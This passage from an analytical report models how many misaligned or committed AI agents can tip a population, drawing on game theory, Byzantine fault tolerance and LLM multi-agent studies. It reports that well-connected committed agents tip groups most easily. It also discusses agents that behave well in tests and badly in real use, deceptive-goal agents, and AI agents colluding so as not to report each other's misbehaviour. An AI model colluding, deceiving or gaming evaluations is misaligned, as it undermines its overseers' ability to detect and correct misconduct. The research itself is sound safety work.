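In a team of ten, a percentage is a misleading measure of tolerance. One hare hunter is below the 25% barrier, but hare hunting still has a 16% chance of taking over if payoffs drive copying. With two hare hunters, the chance is 36%. Anyone running such a team would do better to decide what risk of takeover is acceptable and remove hare hunters one by one than to wait until a third puts the team over the barrier.

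In a single, randomly matched market of a million agents, the barrier is nearly exact, and chance matters only within a few tenths of a percentage point of it. When payoffs have their full effect, hare hunters that start at 24% of the market have practically no chance of taking over, while those that start at 24.9% have a chance of about 12%.

Dividing a large population into isolated teams limits the damage if the share of deviants is above the barrier. If the share is below it, division makes some loss of cooperation more likely, because chance matters more in small teams. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 1,000 isolated teams of ten, with one hare hunter in each. About 160 teams would end up hunting hare, whereas the same agents in one mixed population would almost certainly return to cooperation. With three hare hunters per team, about 440 teams would be expected to return to cooperation,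 whereas the mixed population would almost certainly lose it altogether.

Real deviants won't be spread evenly. If a million agents, 1% of them deviants, are split at random into teams of ten, about 11 of the 100,000 teams will contain three or more deviants. At 10% the number is about 7,000, even though the market as a whole is still far below the barrier. The danger stays local if those teams work separately, but each could start a takeover if they are neighbors in a network like the ring.

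A large population also gives little protection against a type that does as well as the existing agents. Each neutral agent has only a 1/*N* chance of replacing everyone, but a larger population produces proportionally more of them, so the average rate of successful takeovers doesn't depend on *N*. Each takeover does take longer in a larger population. Antal and Scheuring put the time at *N*(*N* − 1) steps, so in a market of a million, each agent would be replaced about a million times on average before the takeover was complete. Drift towards agents that no longer retaliate, which makes most indirect invasions possible, could therefore be a more immediate problem for a team than for a market.

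All these figures for the market assume a million independent decisions. If its agents are all copies of five models, the population size to use for the effects of chance is closer to five, and the exponential waiting times no longer apply.

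## What if misaligned agents persist however badly they do?

When deviants' share of the population is below the invasion barrier, they earn less than residents, so in theory they will dwindle. This happens only if somebody responds to the low earnings by retraining the agents, switching them off or ceasing to copy them. A committed agent keeps its behaviour whatever it earns and whatever others do. A company might run a shopping agent at a loss because it sells the data the agent collects. An attacker might treat the losses as a running cost, and some agents may carry on only because nobody remembers they exist.

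The barrier can't predict how many committed agents there will be, because whoever runs them decides that. The remaining agents switch behaviour once the share of committed agents reaches a level called the tipping share, which depends heavily on how the remaining agents choose what to do.

### Best replies and copying

Suppose each ordinary agent chooses its best reply to the current population, a rule that *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) calls myopic best response. If more than 25% of the stag-hunting population is committed to hunting hares, the others switch to hares too, so the tipping share equals the invasion barrier.

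But committed agents eventually cause larger losses. If 20% of agents hunt hare and respond to payoffs, they almost disappear within eighteen rounds, and the average agent loses about 7.4 in total. If the same 20% are committed, the average agent loses 0.84 every round, so the total loss passes 7.4 in the ninth round and keeps growing.

If committed hare hunters make up more than 25% of the population, the ordinary agents switch to hares and keep hunting hares even if every committed agent leaves. Using committed agents to switch them back would take more than 75% committed stag hunters.

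On a network, misaligned agents may be unable to sway some cooperators, however long they persist. Ye and colleagues describe groups whose members have enough of their links inside the group to keep coordinating whatever outsiders do. In the stag hunt, a cluster of cooperators can withstand any number of committed hare hunters outside it if every member has at least 75% of its dealings with other members.

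If agents copy one another instead of calculating a best reply, the tipping share can be far below the barrier. Take the replicator rule in rounds, with each ordinary agent copying someone whom it picks with a probability proportional to payoff. Hare hunters earn less than cooperators at first, so few agents copy them, but a few do, and the committed ones never switch back. With 1% committed agents, the population settles at 4.7% hare hunters, so each committed agent sustains nearly four imitators. Setting gains equal to losses gives

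4*x*² − (7 − 4*c*)*x* + 3 = 0

where *x* is the share of cooperators. This equation has no solution once *c* exceeds about 1.8%, and cooperation then collapses completely. At 5% committed agents, cooperators are a minority after eleven rounds. The invasion barrier in this population is still 25%.

The gap arises because agents sometimes copy others who are doing worse than they are. If they never did, the tipping share would return to 25%. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) studies a rule that covers the range in between. An agent compares its payoff with another agent's and copies that agent with a probability that rises with the other's advantage. The selection pressure is how steeply this probability rises. With the payoffs of the running example, the rule gives a tipping share of about 5% at a selection pressure of 1 and about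 17% at 10.

Cardillo and Masuda studied committed cooperators in a population of defectors. In a stag hunt with a 50% barrier, lowering the selection pressure from 10 to 1 cut the number of committed cooperators needed to tip the population from about 0.4 per ordinary agent to about 0.08. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, the same rule produced no tipping point, because cooperators never earn more than defectors. In the hawk-dove game, committed cooperators reduced cooperation among the other agents, who exploited them. Adding committed cooperators to a population of defectors therefore helps only in some games.

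### Noisy choice

Agents that aim for the best reply may sometimes miss it, most often when the two options are nearly equal. The usual model is the logit rule. In the stag hunt it makes the probability of hunting stag

1 / (1 + e^(−*A*/*K*))

where *A* is how much more the agent expects from stag than from hares, and *K* is the amount of noise. Szabó and Fáth note that best reply is the limit of this rule as *K* goes to zero. A little noise lowers the tipping share a good deal:

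| Noise *K* | Errors when everyone else hunts stag | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | none | 25% |
| **0.1** | 1 in 22,000 | 14% |
| **0.2** | 0.7% | 6% |
| **0.25** | 1.8% | 2% |
| **0.3** | 3.4% | cooperation fails without any committed agents |

Committed agents lower the value of cooperation, which makes errors more common, and each error lowers it further. Above a noise level of about 0.28, the cooperative state no longer exists. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion*, a 2026 paper on this kind of choice, describes a similar critical noise level in a game about adopting a new technology.

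### Language models that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how language models respond to a majority. They formed groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model, and gave each agent one of two opposing opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. They used nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, but six were trivial, such as pizza or pasta.

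Let *m* be the lead of opinion A, which runs from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair, one S-shaped curve fitted the answers well:

probability of choosing A = ½ (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and answers at random, and at a high β it follows even a slim majority. The number *h* is the model's bias, which is positive if the model leans towards A when the group is evenly split.

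This is the logit rule in another notation. The noisy stag hunt gives exactly the same curve if A is stag hunting, β = 1/*K* and *h* = −½. But De Marzo and colleagues' agents earned nothing, so their curve describes a tendency of the models rather than a response to payoffs.

If conformity is strong enough and bias weak enough, a group has two stable states, one on each side. The condition is that β exceeds 1 and that the size of *h* is below

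√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT.

One such pair for Gemma was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the group always moved to the first. When 70% of agents started with the second, some runs ended on each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with the second. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point. De Marzo and colleagues call a group collectively misaligned if it settles on the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even split. A group can be misaligned in this sense without being wrong.

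To check the condition, they drew 20 random pairs for each model and simulated each pair ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. The formula separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side the model favored.

### How many committed agents tip a group

De Marzo and colleagues then added committed agents, which they call stubborn. They placed 30 agents committed to B alongside 50 ordinary agents, reduced the number committed to B step by step to zero, and then added agents committed to A until there were 30. They then reversed the sweep. In groups with two stable states, the ordinary agents kept their opinion well past the point where the committed agents' side changed, and then flipped abruptly. With the same committed agents present, a group could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the sweep.

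The fitted curve predicts where the flip should come. Write *z* for the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, and suppose that they all support A. The ordinary agents' average position is tanh[β(*m* + *h*)], where *m* is now the lead of A among all agents, committed ones included. Averaging the two groups and rearranging gives the condition for the population to be at rest:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + *z*(1 − *m*)

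Take β = 2 and *h* = 0, so the agents have no leaning of their own. Without committed agents, a group that has settled on B rests at *m* = −0.96, with 98% of agents supporting B. To see how many committed agents each other position requires, solve for *z*:

*z* = (*m* − tanh 2*m*) / (1 − *m*)

This gives 0.07 at *m* = −0.8 and 0.15 at *m* = −0.6. The value peaks at 0.19 near *m* = −0.38 and then falls, so above 0.19 the group cannot settle with a majority for B and moves all the way to A. The tipping point is about 0.19 committed agents per ordinary agent, or 16% of the total. With 50 ordinary agents, ten committed ones are enough. Just before the flip, about 18% of the ordinary agents already support A.

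The counterpart of the invasion barrier in this group is 50%. If some agents switched to A but could switch back, A would spread only if more than half the group held it. Using that 50% to estimate how many committed agents the group could tolerate would give about three times the true number.

The tipping share depends strongly on bias. At β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, the equation gives a tipping share of 4% if the committed agents push in the direction the others already lean, and 28% if they push against it. So if 28% tipped a group against its bias, it would need only 4% committed agents on the other side to tip it back. More conformity makes a group harder to tip in either direction. With no bias, the tipping share is 24% at β = 3.

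Across all models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. Averages over many pairs followed the prediction closely, but individual pairs varied more. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than 10% committed agents were enough to tip the population. A slower sweep might have found lower thresholds, because they allowed 50 update steps after each change in the number of committed agents. If each step updates one agent, as in their main simulations, an ordinary agent had about one chance to respond before the next change.

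### After the committed agents leave

In a separate test on the gender pair, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the removal. On renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 committed agents, more than four for each ordinary one, also moved the group. It went back as soon as they were removed because, unlike the first group, it had no second stable state.

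The agents had no memory, so none could remember the committed agents. Each followed the majority, which consisted of other agents doing the same. Removing the agents that caused a problem may therefore not solve it, and testing the remaining agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still answers normally when alone.

It is uncertain how far this applies to misaligned agents at work. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no payoffs, and nothing depended on their answers. Many of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer, so a model may have little reason to resist a majority. An agent with a memory, or one that could see that a policy was losing money, might hold out longer. The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered.

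Prompt wording and group size mattered less. The curve kept its shape across five wordings and groups of 20 to 500, although the wording changed β and *h* enough to move some pairs in or out of the region with two stable states. In larger groups, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly, and bias tended to fall.

### Conventions with payoffs and memory

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave their agents payoffs and memory. In each encounter, two agents each chose a name from a list, and both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five encounters. Groups of 24 agents agreed on a name without central direction. To test how firm these conventions were, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one of two names and added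 agents committed to the other.

The two names have equal payoffs, which puts the barrier protecting either one at 50%. The smallest committed group that overturned a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. With Llama 3.1 70B, one convention collapsed without any committed agents.

Short memory partly explains the shortfall. Suppose agents use whichever name was more common among their last five partners. An agent will sometimes meet three committed partners out of five by chance, and it then passes the new name on. In a large population of such agents, about 17% must be committed to tip the rest to the new name. *Network resilience*, a 2020 review, presents simulations in which the threshold rises with memory length but stays well below 50% even when agents remember more than 100 encounters.

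Memory alone can't explain why two equally rewarding names have such different thresholds. The models favoured one name, sometimes even when a single agent with an empty memory showed no preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can amplify a model's individual bias, create a new one or override it. A payoff table would therefore predict these populations' behaviour poorly, even though the agents were instructed to maximise their points.

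The thresholds also depend on how long the experimenters wait. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if at least 95% of recent encounters succeeded within 30 rounds, so they would have counted a group that needed 100 rounds as too small.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents at a time by recording how four models respond to every possible memory and then drawing each move from those records. They used eleven pairs of words, and defined the tipping share as the smallest at which the convention flipped in half of the runs. These are their median values, with the "favoured" word being the one that a well-mixed population tends to adopt by itself:

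| Model | Favoured word, everyone meets | Favoured word, four neighbours each | Other word, everyone meets | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| **Phi-4** | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

For most models, a population on a network was easier to tip than one in which everyone could meet, so a threshold from a well-mixed test may be too high for a real deployment. The position of the committed agents mattered even more. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they had the most connections. An operator who only counts misaligned agents would miss this difference and would do better to check the best-connected agents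 first.

Older models of conventions gave a narrower range. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports a threshold of about 10% when two names compete, and 10% to 40% when agents differ in how committed they are. Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of 25%. The stag hunt's barrier is also 25%, but this is a coincidence, since that figure comes from the payoffs for stags and hares.

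### Fewer than one third

Computer scientists have long had their own figure for how many faulty members a group can tolerate, which is fewer than one third. It comes from a problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out in 1982 in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals must agree whether to attack, but they can communicate only by messenger and some are traitors. All loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's.

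With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, so it has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant must obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order.

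The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each playing the parts of *m* generals. That problem has no solution, so coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues give a method that works with that number. A group of ten can tolerate three traitors, but a group of nine can tolerate only two. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, this limit no longer applies.

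Lamport and colleagues' analysis, like the analysis of committed agents, assumes that faulty members persist. It also lets them do anything, including telling different members different things, whereas a committed agent in the stag hunt only hunts hare. But loyal members always follow the prescribed method and never change sides, so faulty behavior can't spread. A group with 20% committed agents is below the one-third limit, yet the conforming group with β = 2 would tip at 16%, because its members follow the majority instead of that method.

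Language-model agents also often fail to agree when there are no saboteurs among them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet only 41.6% of runs without faulty members reached valid agreement. For the better of the two models, just mentioning in the instructions that there might be saboteurs lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding even one saboteur to a group of eight honest agents lowered it sharply. The groups mostly failed by running out of time, and rarely by agreeing on a bad value.

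So committed agents can do harm without converting anyone. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that making 10% of agents stubborn barely moved the groups' average position, by 0.15 at most, but cut the share of Llama groups that reached consensus from 100% to zero. A tipping share would not measure this loss of consensus.

Other groups of language models have tolerated more than one third malicious members. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems kept their consensus with up to six malicious members out of seven (85.7%). This is consistent with the limit from Lamport and colleagues, which applies to guarantees against the worst possible traitors. An honest agent can also work out the answer to a mathematics problem for itself, whereas the agents choosing between opinions or arbitrary names could only go by what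 the others were doing.

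## How can a barrier be estimated from matches between AI agents?

A barrier depends on four payoffs. For a simple strategy such as always hunting hare, they follow from the rules of the game. For a language-model agent they depend on what the agent actually does, so someone has to run matches and record the results. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the resident policy, including its model and instructions, and decide which payoff makes policies spread in the setting of interest.
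2. Collect a set of deviant policies.
3. Run many matches between two residents, between a resident and each deviant, and between two copies of each deviant.
4. Average the results to fill in *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for each deviant, with a margin of error for each.
5. Calculate the barrier against each deviant. If *a* is below *c*, there is none. If *a* is above *c* but *d* isn't above *b*, the barrier is 100%.
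6. Take the smallest barrier.

With ten deviants this takes 21 kinds of match, or 66 if the deviants also play one another in case several kinds arrive together.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, published a table with all the payoffs this needs. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral ones for each of three styles of prompt. GPT-4o turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. With GPT-4o's strategies and the plainest prompt, the average payoffs per round were:

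| | against a cooperative strategy | against an aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **a cooperative strategy earns** | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| **an aggressive strategy earns** | 2.09 | 1.81 |

So *a* − *c* is 0.91, *d* − *b* is 0.26, and the barrier is 0.91/1.17, or 78%. Cooperation has a barrier here because most of the cooperative programs start by cooperating and then behave much like tit for tat. It has none in a single round of this game.

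### Games with more than two players

In a larger group, the matches have to cover every composition of the group. Let *R*ₖ and *D*ₖ be what a resident and a deviant earn when *k* of the other *n* − 1 members are deviants. If groups form at random, the residents' lead is

lead = the sum over *k* of *P*(*k*) × (*R*ₖ − *D*ₖ)

where *P*(*k*) is the binomial probability that exactly *k* of the *n* − 1 others are deviants. A group of 64 has 65 possible compositions for each kind of deviant.

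In a two-player game, the lead changes linearly with the share of deviants, so it crosses zero at most once. In a larger group it can cross several times, and the barrier is the first share at which the lead stops being positive. Suppose four agents avoid a disaster if at least two of them contribute. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and avoiding the disaster raises every agent's payoff by 3. An agent gains by contributing only when exactly one of the other three contributes, so the lead is 9*s*²(1 − *s*) − 1, where *s* is the share of free-riders. The lead is negative until free-riders reach 45% of the population, positive from there to 84%, and then negative again, so contributors have no barrier. The whole curve is more useful than the barrier for a game like this, because it shows that a few free-riders would spread only until they made up 45% of the population, while the other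 55% would go on contributing.

### Small errors in small gaps

The barrier is a ratio, so the same error matters far more when the gaps are small. In these invented examples, each measured barrier is 25%:

| Measured *a* − *c* | Measured *d* − *b* | Barrier if the true *a* − *c* is 0.05 lower | Barrier if it is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.00** | 3.00 | 24% | 26% |
| **0.10** | 0.30 | 14% | 33% |
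| **0.04** | 0.12 | none | 43% |

Write *x* for *a* − *c* and *y* for *d* − *b*, with standard errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, which are the typical sizes of the errors from chance. If the errors are small and independent, the standard error of the barrier is about

√(*y*²*e*₁² + *x*²*e*₂²) / (*x* + *y*)²

With standard errors of 0.05 in both gaps, this is one percentage point for the first example and ten for the second. The approximation fails for the third example, so it would be more honest to report a range from no barrier to 43%.

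More matches reduce the error, but slowly. If the payoff from one match has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 800 matches of each kind to reduce the standard error of *a* − *c* to 0.05, and about 20,000 of each to reduce it to 0.01.

Replaying the same programs also can't show how the payoffs would change with different programs. Each payoff in the GPT-4o table averages over only 25 programs of each type, and the model would write different ones if prompted again. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who repeated the experiment with newer models, warns that the results are specific to the strategies collected from each model. Resampling the programs as well as the matches would give a better margin of error.

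### Searching for the worst deviant

The smallest barrier among the tested deviants is an upper limit on the uniform barrier, because testing more deviants can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. An estimate based on five deviants chosen for convenience could easily be several times too high.

If twenty deviants have the same true barrier, chance will probably make the lowest of their twenty estimates too low. Re-estimating the barrier for the deviant with the lowest estimate, using new matches, corrects this.

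A search for the worst deviant should also score each candidate by the barrier against it, which requires playing the candidate against its own copies as well as the residents. Training or prompting an agent to earn as much as possible against the residents raises *c*. This should find a deviant that beats the residents outright, if there is one, but it can miss deviants that profit from meeting each other. In the running example, a plain defector earns 2 against tit for tat, and so does the deviant that recognises its own kind by an opening defection. A search that scored deviants only against residents would rate the two equally, although the barrier is 89% against the first and 44% against the second.

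The strategies that Willis and colleagues collected in 2025 illustrate the difference. In one prompt style, the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies then earned 2.57 per round against cooperative ones, up from 2.09, because they cooperated more. This also raised the cooperative strategies' payoff against them from 1.55 to 2.53. That was more than the 2.20 that aggressive strategies earned against each other, so the barrier rose from 78% to 100%.

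The 78% is also a barrier against the average aggressive strategy, because the payoffs are averaged over all 25. Willis and colleagues note that performance varied considerably within each set, so the strongest of the 25 may face a lower barrier. They released the programs, so anyone could check this without new output from a model.

Language models could probably do much of the searching. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program before rewriting their own. After the first round, a model acting as judge classified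 only 9.9% of the responses as unrelated to the opponent's program. One agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and picked the move with the best result. A developer could give such an agent the resident's code, ask for a deviant with a low barrier, and return the measured barrier as feedback.

### Barriers in published tables

The 2025 experiment and Zúñiga Bolívar's repeat of it cover six models with three prompt styles each, so we can calculate eighteen barriers protecting cooperative strategies against aggressive ones. Thirteen are 100%, and the table gives the other five and three of the thirteen. "Plain" is the direct prompt, "story" presents the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and "revised" is the style with self-criticism. The last column comes from simulations of twelve agents, eight of them initially aggressive,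 in which copies of successful agents replaced others until only one type was left.

| Model and prompt | *a* − *c* | *d* − *b* | Barrier | Runs that ended all aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, story** | 0.78 | 0.31 | 72% | 65% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, story** | 1.01 | 0.31 | 77% | 60% |
| **GPT-4o, plain** | 0.91 | 0.26 | 78% | 66% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain** | 1.57 | 0.15 | 91% | 36% |
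| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised** | 0.71 | 0.02 | 98% | 56% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised** | 0.28 | −0.10 | 100% | 62% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised** | 0.18 | −0.34 | 100% | 59% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain** | 1.09 | −0.89 | 100% | 12% |

All eighteen barriers are above two-thirds, so in a very large population of cooperative and aggressive agents, an aggressive majority of two-thirds would always lose. In groups of twelve, however, it won between 12% and 66% of the runs.

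The barriers predict these results only loosely. Two of the combinations with a barrier of 100% did about as badly as those with barriers below 80%, because their cooperative strategies were only slightly ahead. The barrier is the share of misaligned agents at which the cooperative strategy loses its lead. It doesn't measure how large the lead is below that share, and when the lead is small, chance has a large effect on the outcome in a small group.

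The full payoff table gives better estimates. For GPT-4o with the plain prompt, the cooperative and neutral strategies earn almost the same, so they can be treated as one type. Antal and Scheuring's formula then gives aggressive agents a 61% chance of taking over a group of twelve if they start as eight of the twelve, and a 21% chance if they start as four. The simulations gave 66% and 14%, and with 100 runs each, random variation could account for both differences. Eight aggressive agents won about as often as they would have if payoffs had no effect, because at that number, according to the table, every type earns about 1.94 per round.

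The barrier's weakness is clearer when agents make random errors. Willis and colleagues reran their 2025 matches with a 10% chance of each move being flipped to its opposite. The payoffs then gave a barrier of 100% in all six combinations of model and prompt. Yet aggressive majorities won more often than before in five of the six, because the errors had shrunk the gap between *a* and *c*. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with revised strategies, cooperative agents scored only 0.03 more per round than aggressive ones, whatever each type's share of the population. When the three types started in equal numbers, 37% of those runs ended all aggressive, close to the one-third expected by chance.

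Always taking the smallest barrier can also mislead. With GPT-4o and the story prompt, neutral strategies earn 2.89 against cooperative ones, which earn only 2.82 among themselves, so cooperative strategies have no barrier against neutral ones. But neutral strategies earn 2.93 among themselves, which is close to full cooperation, and have a barrier of 100% against aggressive strategies. It therefore makes more sense to count them as residents rather than invaders. The difference between cooperative and neutral residents can still matter. With the plain prompt, the barrier against aggressive strategies is 78% for cooperative residents and 74% for neutral ones.

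### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues also varied group size in the later simulation of 512 users who copied one another's AI assistants. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 public-spirited strategies per game. After 2,000 generations of copying, many more public-spirited assistants remained when groups were small. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

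| Game | Public-spirited share, groups of 4 | Public-spirited share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Avoiding a disaster** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to contain only public-spirited assistants and do well. If half of all users are public-spirited, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely public-spirited, while a group of 64 has almost no chance. But the results hardly changed when they ran the simulation with sixteen games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groupings. In the public goods game, part of the difference may simply come from a weaker incentive to free-ride in small groups. A contributor in a group of four gets back half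 of its contribution, so it would gain only 0.5 per round by free-riding, compared with 0.97 in a group of 64.

These results are not enough to calculate a barrier, because Willis and colleagues report the welfare of each mixed group but not each type's payoff within it. Their simulation must already compute the separate payoffs, and publishing them would be enough to plot the residents' lead for each group size.

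### Mechanisms that support cooperation

A population's rules can matter more than its models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points in four games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In single rounds, all of them except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected.

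Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation rational. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. With contracts, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

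The barrier that each mechanism could create against an agent that always defects can be calculated for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Tit for tat then has a barrier of 75%. A mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the one who delegates if only one does, has a barrier of 100%, because two delegators get 2 each and every other pairing gives both players 1. A contract that makes each player pay 2 to a partner who cooperates also has a barrier of 100%, because cooperating then always earns 1 more than defecting.

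To see which models would spread, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. The last two columns give the average gain over universal defection across all four games, where 100% is what full cooperation would earn:

| Mechanism | Possible barrier in the prisoner's dilemma | Gain with equal shares | Gain after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
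| **None** | none | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 75% | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 100% | 80% | 100% |

With a mechanism in place, the occasional defectors declined. Under contracts these were mainly GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and their decline helped Claude, which had sometimes been too generous to them. This fits the theory, but the test was mild because the defectors were mostly weaker models that failed to use the mechanism well. A capable agent trying to exploit a contract might have done better. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a population that starts there may not leave.

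*CoopEval* provides about half of the data needed to estimate a barrier. Its tables give each model's payoff against the final population, which is roughly *c*, and the final population's own average, which is roughly *a*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the average is 1.98 and GPT-4o gets 1.83, with a margin of error of 0.11, so the gap of 0.15 is barely larger than the error. The gap is much clearer with a mediator, where the figures are 2.00 and 1.14. Finding *d* − *b* requires the payoffs for individual pairings, which Tewolde and colleagues show in charts. They ran each combination only three times and caution that results for single combinations may not be statistically significant.

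A fourth mechanism, reputation, worked less well. Players met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, but they achieved only 32% of the possible gain. When they could also see the records of the partner's past partners, the figure fell to 23%. The replicator dynamics can't be run on these results because no payoff belongs to a fixed pairing.

### Agents that read each other's code

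Agents that can read each other's code can decide before the first move whether to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model Kimi-K2 one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so with deception where useful. For each pair of goals they ran ten series of ten matches, and the agents rewrote their programs between matches. The researchers then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics.

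In one game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Agents that maximised their own score took over from every starting mixture, so cooperative agents had no barrier against them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. Cooperative agents must therefore have some positive barrier against deceptive ones, but the chart has no printed values, so we can't tell how high it is. The barrier formula also assumes that policies stay fixed, but the agents' policies changed over the ten matches, and averaging the results hides this.

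Agents outside a laboratory will rarely see each other's complete code. A simple calculation shows what partial knowledge could do. In Skyrms's one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose that residents recognise a defector with probability *p* and then defect too, but otherwise cooperate. They never mistake each other for defectors. A resident gets 3 from another resident and 1 + *p* from a defector, while a defector gets 4 − 2*p* from a resident and 2 from another defector. This gives

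barrier = (2*p* − 1) / *p*

if *p* is above one half, and no barrier otherwise. The barrier is 33% at *p* = 0.6, 89% at *p* = 0.9 and 100% at *p* = 1. In this model a little transparency achieves nothing, and cooperation becomes stable only above a critical level.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies partial transparency in general. Each program in the model receives a belief about its opponent, which may or may not identify the opponent exactly. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could last in equilibrium and how much the replicator dynamics selected.

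They also prove that transparency is useless if every player can switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. The stable outcomes (without randomisation) are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Their example is testing, where an agent that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and badly in real use.

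When programs can prove facts about each other, it may be possible to fill in a payoff table without running any matches. Duclaux and colleagues study one program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and another that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If the first can search through long enough proofs, two copies of it cooperate. When it meets the second program, it defects and the second cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove by a symmetry that two copies of the second program defect against each other, although it sounds friendlier than the first. With Skyrms's payoffs, *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2, so the first program has a barrier of 100% against the second, with no margin of error.

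A high barrier is undesirable when the agents are cooperating to collude. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model collusion, for example between AI agents that are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour. In this model, an agent that reports is the deviant, and greater transparency makes the colluding population harder to break up.

### Changing the stakes

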